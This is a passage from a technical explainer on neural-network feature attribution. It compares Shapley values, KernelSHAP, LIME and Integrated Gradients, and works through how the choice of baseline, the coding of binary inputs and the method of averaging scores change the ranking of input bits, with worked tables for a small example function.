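With two features, a feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last. The amount it adds when it comes last is its occlusion score. The table also includes an example from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that introduced SHAP. In this example, a patient with only a fever or only a cough has a sickness score of 5, a patient with both has a score of 2, and a patient with neither has a score of 0.

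| Function, at (1,1) | Output minus baseline output | Each bit, added last (occlusion) | Each bit, added first | Shapley value of each bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sickness score | 2 | −3 | 5 | 1 |

Shapley values always have the completeness property, because the changes in output from adding the bits in any one order sum to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. But they can fail to show the effect of flipping a bit. AND and OR get the same scores at (1,1), although flipping one bit there changes only the output of AND. For the sickness score, each symptom gets +1, although curing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5.

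Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit for that 2 between the two symptoms. The most common answers matched the Shapley values much better than they matched other methods' scores. This supports the Shapley value as a model of how people divide credit, but it doesn't show what the network would do if a bit changed.

The usual argument for Shapley values is that they are the only way of dividing v that satisfies completeness, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom, which gives 0 to a feature that never adds anything. Lundberg and Lee proposed replacing some of these with consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set. They believed that this made symmetry unnecessary, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a counterexample.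 Scoring each feature by what it adds in one fixed order is also consistent and complete, but for an AND of three bits it gives 1 to the last bit and 0 to the others, while Shapley gives 1/3 to each.

### Filling in the absent features

A network with n inputs needs n values, so v(S) depends on what stands in for the absent features. There are three common choices:

- Baseline filling uses one fixed input, such as all zeros.

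- Marginal filling takes the absent features from data samples, regardless of the features already present, and averages the outputs. The set of samples is the background distribution.

- Conditional filling also averages over data, but only over samples that agree with x on the features in S.

The marginal scores equal the average of the baseline scores, with each background sample serving as the baseline in turn. This assumes that all the absent features are drawn from the same sample. Drawing each from a different sample breaks their correlations and can even change the sum of the scores. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of an AND of two bits that are always equal and are 1 half the time. At (1,1) the scores add up to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if the bits come from the same sample, but to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 if they come from different ones.

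With marginal filling, how often a bit is 1 also affects its score. For the function a + b, suppose a is 1 in 10% of samples and b in 50%, independently. At (1,1), a scores 0.9 and b scores 0.5, even though they have the same role in the function. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable, because the value further from its average explains more of why the output is unusual.

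Conditional filling can give credit to a bit that the network never uses. In the first section's example of two identical bits, f = a, yet b gets 1/4 when both bits are 1. Adding b first leaves only samples in which a is also 1, so v rises from 1/2 to 1. This does not contradict the dummy axiom, which applies to v rather than to f.

Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same thing in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only 3 of its 10 features. Conditional filling gave the other 7 nonzero scores, while baseline filling gave them 0. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives another linear example, in which a feature with a coefficient of 0 scores as high as a correlated feature that the model uses.

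Conditional filling is also hard to compute. The simplest approach is to look for samples that match x on the bits in S, but among a million random 64-bit strings, only about one matches on 20 given bits. When a further bit rules out that last match, v jumps to f(x), and the bit gets credit for the jump whether or not the network uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an extreme case with continuous features, in which none of the sample's values occurs elsewhere in the data. The first feature added then always gets the whole difference, so all features end up with equal scores.

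SHAP's definition uses conditional filling, but Lundberg and Lee approximate it with marginal filling by assuming that the features are independent. The marginal version is now more widely used, according to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025). Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal filling. In one experiment, they fitted small linear models to smartphone motion data and took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its difference from its mean. The marginal scores came closer to this than the conditional ones. However, for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the experiment shows how far apart the two versions can be, but not which one is right.

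The main argument for conditional filling is that marginal filling runs the model on combinations of values that never occur. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional filling in risk management for this reason. If the bits are independent, both versions give the same scores.

### SHAP and KernelSHAP

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used Shapley values to explain single predictions before SHAP existed, estimating the values by sampling. With SHAP, Lundberg and Lee added a common framework and a new way to estimate the values.

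In the framework, an explanation is itself a simple model:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Six existing methods, including DeepLift, produce explanations of this form and differ in how they choose the numbers φᵢ. The estimator, KernelSHAP, finds those numbers by fitting g to the network's outputs:

1. Draw a number of sets S at random.

2. For each one, keep the sample's values for the features in S, fill in the rest from the background samples, and average the network's outputs to get v(S).

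3. Choose the φᵢ that minimize the squared differences between g and v, while requiring g to be exactly right when no features are present and when all are.

The fit yields Shapley values if each set has the weight

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. In practice, KernelSHAP draws sets with probabilities proportional to these weights. Very small and very large sets count most, since they show most clearly what a single feature does. With 7 features, a set of one or six has a weight of 1/7, and a set of three or four has a weight of 1/70.

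For AND at (1,1), the two sets with one bit present both have v = 0, so the fit minimizes φₐ² + φ_b². The scores must add up to 1, which puts the minimum at φₐ = φ_b = 1/2.

Using all possible sets gives the exact values, but n features have 2ⁿ sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. A 64-bit ciphertext has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ sets, so only a sample of them can be used. With 2,000 sets and 100 background samples, KernelSHAP runs the network 200,000 times to explain one ciphertext, compared with 65 times for occlusion with a fixed baseline. Faster approximations, such as expected gradients and DeepSHAP, use the network's gradients or internal structure.

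Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured the sampling error by explaining one prediction about a person's income 250 times. Nearly all of the error was random variation between runs rather than systematic bias. They developed a provably unbiased version, but its scores varied more, so they recommend the original. The unbiased version's variance is inversely proportional to the number of sets, so halving the typical error takes four times as many sets. The original appeared to follow the same pattern.

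One improvement that adds little computation is to pair each set with its complement, the set of all features not in it. Covert and Lee found that this made both versions converge faster, and the software package *shapr* (2025) also uses it.

A completeness check can show that Integrated Gradients used too few steps, but not that KernelSHAP used too few sets, because KernelSHAP forces the scores to add up to the right total however poor the individual scores are. The same is true of estimates that average over randomly drawn orders, because the scores from each order already add up to the right total. It is safer to repeat the calculation with new random sets and see how much the scores change, or to use the error estimates that Covert and Lee provide.

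LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also fits a linear model to the outputs for inputs with some features replaced. It gives more weight to inputs closer to the sample and usually adds a penalty to keep the explanation simple. It doesn't require the scores to add up. For AND at (1,1), suppose each replaced bit halves an input's weight, so the four inputs have weights 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. Without a penalty, the best fit gives each bit 2/3. Equal weights give each bit 1/2, and as the weights fall off more steeply, the scores approach 1, the occlusion score. LIME's scores therefore depend on how quickly the weights decline, a setting that Lundberg and Lee criticize as heuristic. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) also found that switching from LIME's usual weights to the Shapley weights significantly changes how the scores divide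 up nonlinear effects. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that with the Shapley weights and no penalty, the procedure becomes KernelSHAP.

### The link with Integrated Gradients

Shapley values with a fixed baseline and Integrated Gradients both divide f(x) − f(x′) among the features. Sundararajan and Najmi describe Integrated Gradients as following the diagonal of a cube from the baseline to the input, and the Shapley value as averaging over all routes along the cube's edges. A route along the edges changes one feature at a time, so when the features are bits, each step ends at a valid input.

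The two methods agree exactly in a case from the previous section, where the network's output between the corners is linear in each bit. Such an output is a polynomial, like a + b − 2ab for XOR. *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972) introduced this way of extending a function from the corners to the whole cube.

To see why the methods agree, we can use a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. The polynomial is a sum of terms, each a constant c times the product of some k bits.

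- Integrated Gradients: at the point (α, …, α), the term's slope for each of its k bits is c·αᵏ⁻¹. The average of this over α from 0 to 1 is c/k.

- Shapley: the term stays at 0 until the last of its k bits is present, and then it jumps to c. Each bit comes last in 1/k of the orders, so each gets c/k.

Both methods are linear, so if they agree on every term, they agree on the sum. The argument also works for other bit inputs and baselines. A bit that equals its baseline value gets 0 from both methods, and one can recode the others so that 0 stands for the baseline value and 1 for the actual value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) established the underlying result. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that the two methods also agree for smooth additive functions, in which each feature contributes separately.

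There is another way to see the connection, using probabilities. Along the diagonal, the coordinate α can stand for the probability that each feature is present, independently of the rest. The slope of Owen's polynomial for feature i is then the average amount that i adds to a random set. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes this slope as the sum, over all sets S without i, of

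α^|S| · (1 − α)^(n − 1 − |S|) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Integrating the first two factors from 0 to 1 gives |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, which is exactly the weight in Shapley's formula.

This also lets us estimate the scores without writing out the polynomial or the full truth table. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) uses the same probabilistic form. The algorithm draws α at random, includes each other feature with probability α, and measures how much adding feature i changes the output. With a fixed baseline, each draw takes two runs of the network. The average change approaches the Integrated Gradients score that the network would have if it were linear in each bit between the corners, even though every run uses a valid bit string.

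Real networks rarely behave like that between the corners. The Shapley value depends only on the outputs at the corners, so if the exact Integrated Gradients and Shapley scores differ for the same bit input and baseline, the cause must be how the network interpolates. For example, Integrated Gradients gives scores of 2/3 and 1/3 for the previous section's relu(2a + b − 2) at (1,1), but the Shapley values are both 1/2, as they are for any network that computes AND on bits.

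An example from Sundararajan and Najmi, rewritten here for bits, shows that this can also happen with smooth functions. The function (5a + b)³ equals 216 at (1,1). Integrated Gradients divides this into 180 for a and 36 for b, the same 5:1 ratio as the coefficients. The Shapley values are 170 and 46, because on bits the function equals 125a + b + 90ab, and Shapley splits the last term equally between a and b.

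### Scores for the example function

This table gives the scores for the function F from the first section at the all-ones input, where F = 5. The scores should add up to 5 with zeros as the baseline. With the data as the background, they should add up to 5 − 1.55 = 3.45, because the average of F is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.55.

| Score at the all-ones input | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 | x7 | Total |
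|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, baseline of zeros | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Occlusion, data as background | 2.7 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Shapley, baseline of zeros | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Shapley, data as background | 2.7 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 3.45 |

The occlusion scores in the first row are the flip effects, since every bit is 1. The Shapley values in the third row match the Integrated Gradients scores for the polynomial version of F, as they must given the link between the methods. The Shapley values would be the same for the relu version, but Integrated Gradients gave 0.67 to x5 and 0.33 to x6 there.

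The last row comes from adding up the parts of F:

- For a linear term, the score is the coefficient times the bit's distance from its average. This gives 3·(1 − 0.1) = 2.7 for x1 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for x2.

- The XOR of x3 and x4 averages 1/2. Adding one of the two bits leaves that average unchanged, because the other is still random. Adding the second lowers it to 0. Each bit gets ½·0 + ½·(−½) = −0.25.

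- The AND of x5 and x6 averages 1/4. The first bit raises this to 1/2 and the second raises it to 1, so each gets ½·¼ + ½·½ = 0.375.

The bits in F are independent, so marginal and conditional filling give the same scores. The XOR bits tie with the unused x7 in the Shapley values with a baseline of zeros, but with the data as the background their scores are negative, because this sample's XOR is below the average over the data.

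The score of 2.7 for x1 depends on the data as well as on F. If x1 were 1 in half of all samples instead of a tenth, its score here would drop to 1.5, although flipping it would still change F by 3. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy et al., 2025) objects to this dependence because a score for one sample then reflects how the model behaves on very different samples. It proposes varying the absent features only slightly around the sample and scoring each feature by how much fixing it reduces the variance of the output. Its implementation uses Gaussian noise, so applying it unchanged to bits would bring back the values between 0 and 1 that occlusion and Shapley values avoid.

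## How do the baseline and the coding of a bit change its score?

A bit that equals its baseline value scores 0 in Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, occlusion and Shapley values. The usual baseline is all zeros, so every bit that equals 0 scores 0, even if that 0 determined the output. Gradient times input also gives these bits a score of 0.

### When a zero decides the output

The output of a AND b at (1,0) is 0 because b is 0. Flipping b would change the output to 1, while flipping a would change nothing. Against the baseline (0,0), the scores are (0, 0), so b looks as irrelevant as a. Against the baseline (1,1), they are (0, −1), and b gets the whole drop from 1 to 0.

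Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, warn of this effect for binary features. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give a medical example. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but a zero baseline gives it no credit for a prediction that the patient is in danger.

The methods are designed to behave this way. SHAP's missingness axiom requires a score of 0 for a feature at its baseline value. *InstaSHAP* (2025) suggests calling a feature a "local dummy" if it makes no difference in one sample's comparison, as opposed to a feature that the function never uses. Both kinds of feature score 0, so the score alone doesn't show which kind a feature is.

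Sometimes 0 means "absent". In a molecular fingerprint, a bit is 1 if the molecule contains certain fragments and 0 if it contains none of them. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* describes an earlier study that applied KernelSHAP to more than 2,000 such features. The domain experts could not use the explanations because they gave so much importance to absent fragments. An all-zero baseline would have removed those scores, including any for absences that mattered.

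Cui and Fan (2026) defend the all-zero baseline for images in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. They argue that people implicitly compare a picture with a black one when they describe it, and that networks also work from pixel values measured from 0. This makes sense when 0 means no light, but in a ciphertext 0 does not represent absence any more than 1 does.

### The same bit in different codings

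Many networks receive bits as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. Zero is then midway between the two values, so an all-zero baseline no longer means that every bit is 0.

The example function F contains the term 3·x1. Recoding the bit as s1 = 2·x1 − 1 turns this term into 1.5 + 1.5·s1. When x1 is 0, s1 is −1, so the bit's score against a zero baseline is 1.5·(−1) = −1.5, compared with 0 in the original coding. The table adds two more codings. Standardizing subtracts the bit's mean, 0.1, and divides by its standard deviation, 0.3. Reversing swaps 0 and 1.

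| Coding | Code for x1 = 0 | Code for x1 = 1 | Score when x1 = 0 | Score when x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| −1 and +1 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standardized | −0.33 | 3 | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| Reversed | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

F gives the same outputs in all four codings. The two scores in each row differ by 3, the flip effect, but the coding determines how that difference is split between the 1 and the 0.

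Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a copy for values from −1 to 0 by adjusting only the constants in the first layer. The two networks had identical predictions and gradients, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps for each network. Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both when the baseline was a black image, which is 0 in one coding and −1 in the other.

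Recoding the baseline along with the data keeps the scores from changing with the coding. Sundararajan and Najmi make this an axiom, affine scale invariance, which requires a temperature to get the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If bits are coded as −1 and +1, the baseline "all bits 0" becomes a list of −1s. Gradient times input has no separate baseline to convert, so its scores always depend on the coding.

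Plain gradients depend on the distance between a bit's two codes, not on where zero lies. Coding the bits as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 halves every slope and leaves the ranking unchanged. Standardizing multiplies each slope by the bit's standard deviation, so the slope for x1 falls from 3 to 0.9 and the slope for x2 falls from 1 to 0.5. The slope for x1 is then 1.8 times the slope for x2 instead of 3 times, only because x1 is rarely 1.

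### What each baseline compares

A baseline turns "why this output?" into "why this output rather than that one?" *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts it as an advantage that an explicit baseline states the question, and Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, also find that changing the reference value changes the question. For bits, the main options are:

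- All zeros: which of the sample's 1s account for its output?

- All ones: which of its 0s account for it?

- The midpoint, with every bit at 1/2: what does each bit add compared with a value halfway between 0 and 1?

- The data mean: what sets this sample apart from the average input?

- A matched sample: why does this sample get a different output from a similar one?

- Many samples: why does this output differ from the average output?

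The next table shows the scores under these baselines for the sample 0110101 from the first section, where F = 2. The scores are Integrated Gradients for the polynomial version of F, and they equal the Shapley values. The matched sample is 1110111, which differs from 0110101 only in x1 and x6.

| Baseline | F at the baseline | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 | x7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
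| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All ones | 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Midpoint | 2.75 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Data mean | 1.55 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Matched sample | 6 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| Many samples | 1.55 on average | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0 | 0.45 |

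Bit x1 has the largest flip effect, but with an all-zeros baseline its score ties with that of the unused x7. With an all-ones baseline, x1 has the largest score. Each of the six rows correctly decomposes the difference it describes.

The midpoint and the data mean are usually not bit strings, so the network's output there can be arbitrary. Of the two XOR networks in the second section, relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1) outputs 1 at (1/2, 1/2), while relu(a − b) + relu(b − a) outputs 0. At (1,1), Integrated Gradients with the midpoint as baseline therefore gives each bit −1/2 in the first network and 0 in the second, even though their truth tables are identical. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* describes a similar problem in particle physics data, where every charge is −1 or +1 but the average is near 0, a charge no particle has.

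Networks that read DNA also need a baseline. *Genome-wide nucleotide-resolution model of single-strand break site reveals species evolutionary hierarchy* (2022) uses a mean baseline with 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for the letters A, C, G and T at every position. Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results both with letter frequencies like these and with several shuffled copies of the sequence as baselines, averaging the scores. The shuffled copies have the advantage of being valid inputs.

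A matched sample is also a valid input, but someone has to choose it. For house-price data with mostly binary features, *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* considered only references that differed from the sample in at least 12 features. From the 20 nearest of these, it picked the one whose prediction differed most from the sample's. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) calls a baseline "dynamic" if it can change from sample to sample. Scores from different samples are then measured against different baselines, which makes them harder to average.

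### Does the baseline need a neutral output?

Another approach is to choose the baseline by the network's output on it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that this output is near zero, so that the scores explain the output on the sample and not the output on the baseline. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attributions on molecules, uses an all-zero baseline because all its networks predict that no pattern is present in that input.

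A baseline with a near-zero output can still give misleading attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a picture of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed change can have a score of zero for "elephant". If that picture is the baseline, the attributions may reflect its artifacts. For AND, the baseline (0,0) has an output of 0, as recommended, but the 0 that decided the output at (1,0) received no score with that baseline.

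For classifiers, Izzo and colleagues propose a baseline where the network is undecided, such as a predicted probability of 0.5. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, go further and say that a baseline lies on the decision boundary by definition. They search for points on that boundary and choose one for each sample. This suits a question like "why did the network accept this input and not reject it?" Izzo and colleagues prove that such a baseline exists for single-layer networks, but their proof assumes continuous features. With bits, one flip can move the probability from 0.4 to 0.6, and there may be no valid string with a probability in between.

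### Averaging over many baselines

Using many baselines avoids the choice of a single string, and a bit usually differs from at least some of them. Expected gradients applies Integrated Gradients to baselines from a background distribution and averages the scores:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Here x′ is a random baseline and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Each draw picks both a new baseline and a new point on the path, so it needs only one gradient. Apart from sampling error, the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues found that this sum converges more slowly than it does with a single baseline.

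Sarpong and Commey give the same formula under the name GradientSHAP. Captum's version also adds Gaussian noise to the input, which is as unsuitable for bits as it is in SmoothGrad. DeepSHAP, which Captum lists as DeepLIFT SHAP, runs DeepLift against each baseline and averages the results. With 100 baselines, it takes about 100 times as much computation as DeepLift.

For AND at (1,0), written as a·b, the four possible baselines give these Integrated Gradients scores:

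| Baseline | Score of a | Score of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 1/8 | −3/8 | −1/4 |

The deciding 0 now gets the larger score. Bit a gets a small score because a 1 there makes the AND more likely to be 1 than it is on average, even though flipping a in this sample doesn't change the output.

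Averaging over baselines does not remove the dependence on how the network computes AND. The output of relu(a + b − 1) stays at 0 along the path from (0,1) to (1,0), so the baseline (0,1) gives (0, 0) instead of (1/2, −1/2). Expected gradients and DeepSHAP then both give averages of 0 for a and −1/4 for b. Shapley values averaged over the same four baselines are 1/8 and −3/8 for any network that computes AND on bits.

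Averaging the scores is different from averaging the baselines and scoring once. For relu(a + b − 1), the average of the four baselines is (1/2, 1/2), where the output is 0. On the path from there to (1,0), a + b is always 1, so both bits score 0, which again hides the role of b. Averaging the scores keeps that role visible because the baseline (1,1) contributes its own score.

The two procedures agree if the output is linear in each bit and the background bits are independent. This is why the data mean and many samples gave the same row for F. If the bits are correlated, the procedures can disagree even for a·b. Suppose a and b are always equal, and both are 1 with probability 1/2. At (1,1), averaging the scores over the baselines (0,0) and (1,1) gives each bit 1/4, while the single baseline (1/2, 1/2) gives each bit 3/8.

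The background distribution is still a choice. To explain why a network recognizes a ciphertext, one could use random strings as the background, so that the scores show what makes this input look unlike random bits. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, did something similar for a network that separated simulated signals of a hypothetical particle from ordinary background events in particle collisions. They averaged the scores over 200 background events and compared the resulting feature ranking with the one from a zero baseline. Both rankings put the same feature first, but three of the other four features in the top five were different.

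They then trained new networks on only the top-ranked features. The ranking from background events gave higher accuracy with fewer than about 15 features, but the difference disappeared beyond that. This supports using the averaged baseline to find informative features. It is weaker evidence about what the original network relied on, because each new network could learn to use its features differently.

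### Is there a best baseline?

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on an image classifier in 2020. Any single-color baseline is blind to its own color, so they tried several alternatives:

- The valid image farthest from the input. This avoids the blind spot but carries a lot of information about the original image. For bits, it is the string with every bit flipped.

- A blurred copy of the input, which favors fine detail.

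- Random noise, either uniform or centered on the input. A single noisy image can match some pixels by chance, so they also averaged over many.

- Images from the training data, with expected gradients.

Sturmfels and colleagues tested the resulting rankings by removing the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images and measuring how fast the network's score for the right class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. A blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. In another test, which removed a box around the center of each map, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random. They did not name a best baseline.

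The result for blurring suggests that the comparison is circular, because the test also needs a definition of "absent". *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows for a simple model that if the test replaces pixels with zeros, ranking them by gradient times input scores better than any other ranking. Even large differences in score are therefore hard to interpret. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), Integrated Gradients scored 0.16 with a zero baseline, 0.27 with a mean image and 0.30 with a blurred one, on a test where higher is better. The baseline clearly affects the score, but the score may partly measure how well the baseline fits the test.

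Text is closer to the case of bits because its inputs are discrete. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared zero, mask, padding and mean baselines on text and found that the results depended only weakly on the choice, with a slight preference for zero. Text networks represent each word as a list of numbers, and according to Sundararajan and colleagues, training tends to bring the numbers for unimportant words close to zero. Zero is therefore a plausible stand-in for "no information" in text. This reason for using zero doesn't apply to a raw input bit, because training doesn't change its two codes.

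*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a special mask symbol as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. The model is trained to fill in words hidden behind this symbol, so the symbol comes to represent "no information at this position". The same idea could work for bits coded as −1 and +1, if random bits are replaced with 0 during training so that the network learns to treat 0 as "unknown". This only helps when training a new network, because an existing one has never learned to treat 0 that way.

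## How does the way of averaging over samples change the ranking?

With a chosen method and baseline, each input bit gets a score on each sample. To rank the bits overall, we need to combine each bit's scores into one number. Most people average the absolute values, but other summaries are just as easy to compute and can rank the bits differently.

### Seven ways to summarize a column of scores

In this table, s is the score of one bit in one sample, abs(s) is its absolute value, and N is the number of samples.

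| Rule | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | Σ s / N | Does the bit raise or lower the output on balance, compared with the baseline? |
| Size of the signed mean | abs(Σ s / N) | How strong is that balance, in whichever direction? |
| Mean absolute score | Σ abs(s) / N | How large is the bit's score on average? |
| Root mean square | √(Σ s² / N) | The same, but with extra weight on large scores |
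| Median | middle value of abs(s) | How large is the score in an ordinary sample? |
| Maximum | largest abs(s) | How large does the score ever get? |
| Top-k share | share of samples where abs(s) is among the k largest | How often is the bit one of the leading ones? |

The SHAP software library uses the mean absolute score for its global bar chart. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) names the mean absolute and mean squared scores as the two most common choices. Taking the square root of the mean squared score does not change the ranking. *φ-Table* (2025) notes that reports usually rank by size without summarizing direction, uncertainty or stability.

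### The example function under each rule

This table applies the rules to the polynomial version of F = 3·x1 + x2 + (x3 XOR x4) + (x5 AND x6). As before, x1 scores 3 in a tenth of the samples and x2 scores 1 in half of them.

| Rule, Integrated Gradients with zeros | x1 | x2 | x3 and x4, each | x5 and x6, each | x7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Mean absolute score | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
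| Root mean square | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Top-1 share | 10% | 45% | 22.5% | 5.6% | 0% |

Half of x2's scores are 0 and half are 1, so any number from 0 to 1 is a valid median, and the table gives the midpoint, 0.5. The top-1 share counts every bit that ties for first place, unless its score is 0.

x2 ranks above x1 by mean absolute score, but below it by root mean square or maximum. The root mean square changes the order because the mean square equals the square of the mean absolute score plus the variance of the absolute scores. For x1, these terms are 0.09 and 0.81, so 90% of its mean square comes from variation between samples.

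Whitehouse and colleagues also consider exponents other than 1 and 2. If we raise the absolute scores to the power q, average them and take the q-th root, x1 gets 3·0.1^(1/q) and x2 gets 0.5^(1/q). x2 ranks first until q reaches ln 5 / ln 3, or about 1.46, where the two are equal, and x1 ranks first above that. The convenience of squares seems to be the only reason to prefer an exponent of 2 to one of 1.4.

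The ranking also depends on how often x1 is 1. The mean absolute score of x1 would exceed that of x2 if x1 were 1 in more than one sample in 6, but one sample in 18 is enough for its root mean square score to exceed x2's.

The median gives x1 the same score as the unused x7. With a baseline of zeros, this happens to any bit that is 0 in more than half of the samples, however large its flip effect. The top-1 share ranks x1 below the XOR bits.

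The maximum has the opposite weakness, because it depends on a single sample. In a set of 20 samples, x1 has a 12% chance of never being 1, in which case its maximum is 0 instead of 3. The SHAP documentation suggests sorting by the maximum to find features with large effects on individual people, since the mean absolute score emphasizes broad average impact more.

*Summarize with Caution* (2022) warns against relying too much on averages when checking a model for fairness. An average can lower the rank of a feature like x1, which matters a lot for a tenth of the people in the data.

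Shapley values with the data as the background give different numbers for the same function:

| Rule, Shapley values with data as background | x1 | x2 | x3 and x4, each | x5 and x6, each | x7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute score | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Root mean square | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
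| Maximum | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Top-1 share | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-2 share | 32.5% | 100% | 0% | 45% | 0% |

Now x1 also has a score when it is 0, because a 0 makes the output slightly lower than average. It scores 2.7 in a tenth of the samples and −0.3 in the rest, so its mean absolute score is 0.27 + 0.27 = 0.54, just ahead of x2. But the top-2 share ranks x1 below x5 and x6, because one of those two often scores 0.375 in samples where x1 scores only −0.3.

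The XOR bits and the AND bits have equal mean absolute scores here, although flipping an XOR bit changes F by 1 on average and flipping an AND bit changes it by only 0.5. The tie follows from a decomposition that *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) connects to Shapley values. When features are independent, a function is the sum of its mean, an effect for each single feature, and a joint effect for each group of features. A feature's Shapley value is its single effect plus an equal share of each joint effect that includes it. The XOR consists of its mean and a joint effect of ±1/2, so each bit scores ±1/4. The AND has single effects of ±1/4 and a joint effect of ±1/4, and the absolute scores of its bits also average 1/4.

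Occlusion doesn't divide joint effects among bits. If the bits are independent and the data serve as the background, a bit that is 1 in a fraction p of samples has a mean absolute occlusion score of 2p(1 − p) times its average flip size. For F, these scores equal the first section's scores for redrawing each bit at random, so the XOR bits tie with x2. To rank bits by flip effect instead, one can divide each score by 2p(1 − p), which recovers the average flip size and so corrects for the rarity of x1.

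Detecting small gaps between these averages also takes many samples. In a set of 100 samples, x2 overtakes x1 in mean absolute Shapley value whenever eight or fewer of the samples have x1 = 1, even if the individual scores are exact. This happens in about 32% of such sets. The gap of 0.04 reaches twice its standard error at about 1,300 samples.

Whitehouse and colleagues derive confidence intervals for both common averages when the scores describe the true relationship between features and outcome, which must be estimated from data. The mean absolute score is harder to handle because the absolute value has a kink at 0. The problem is easier for a fixed network with exact scores and a fixed background, where the ordinary standard error of a mean is enough.

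### Why signed means of SHAP values are zero

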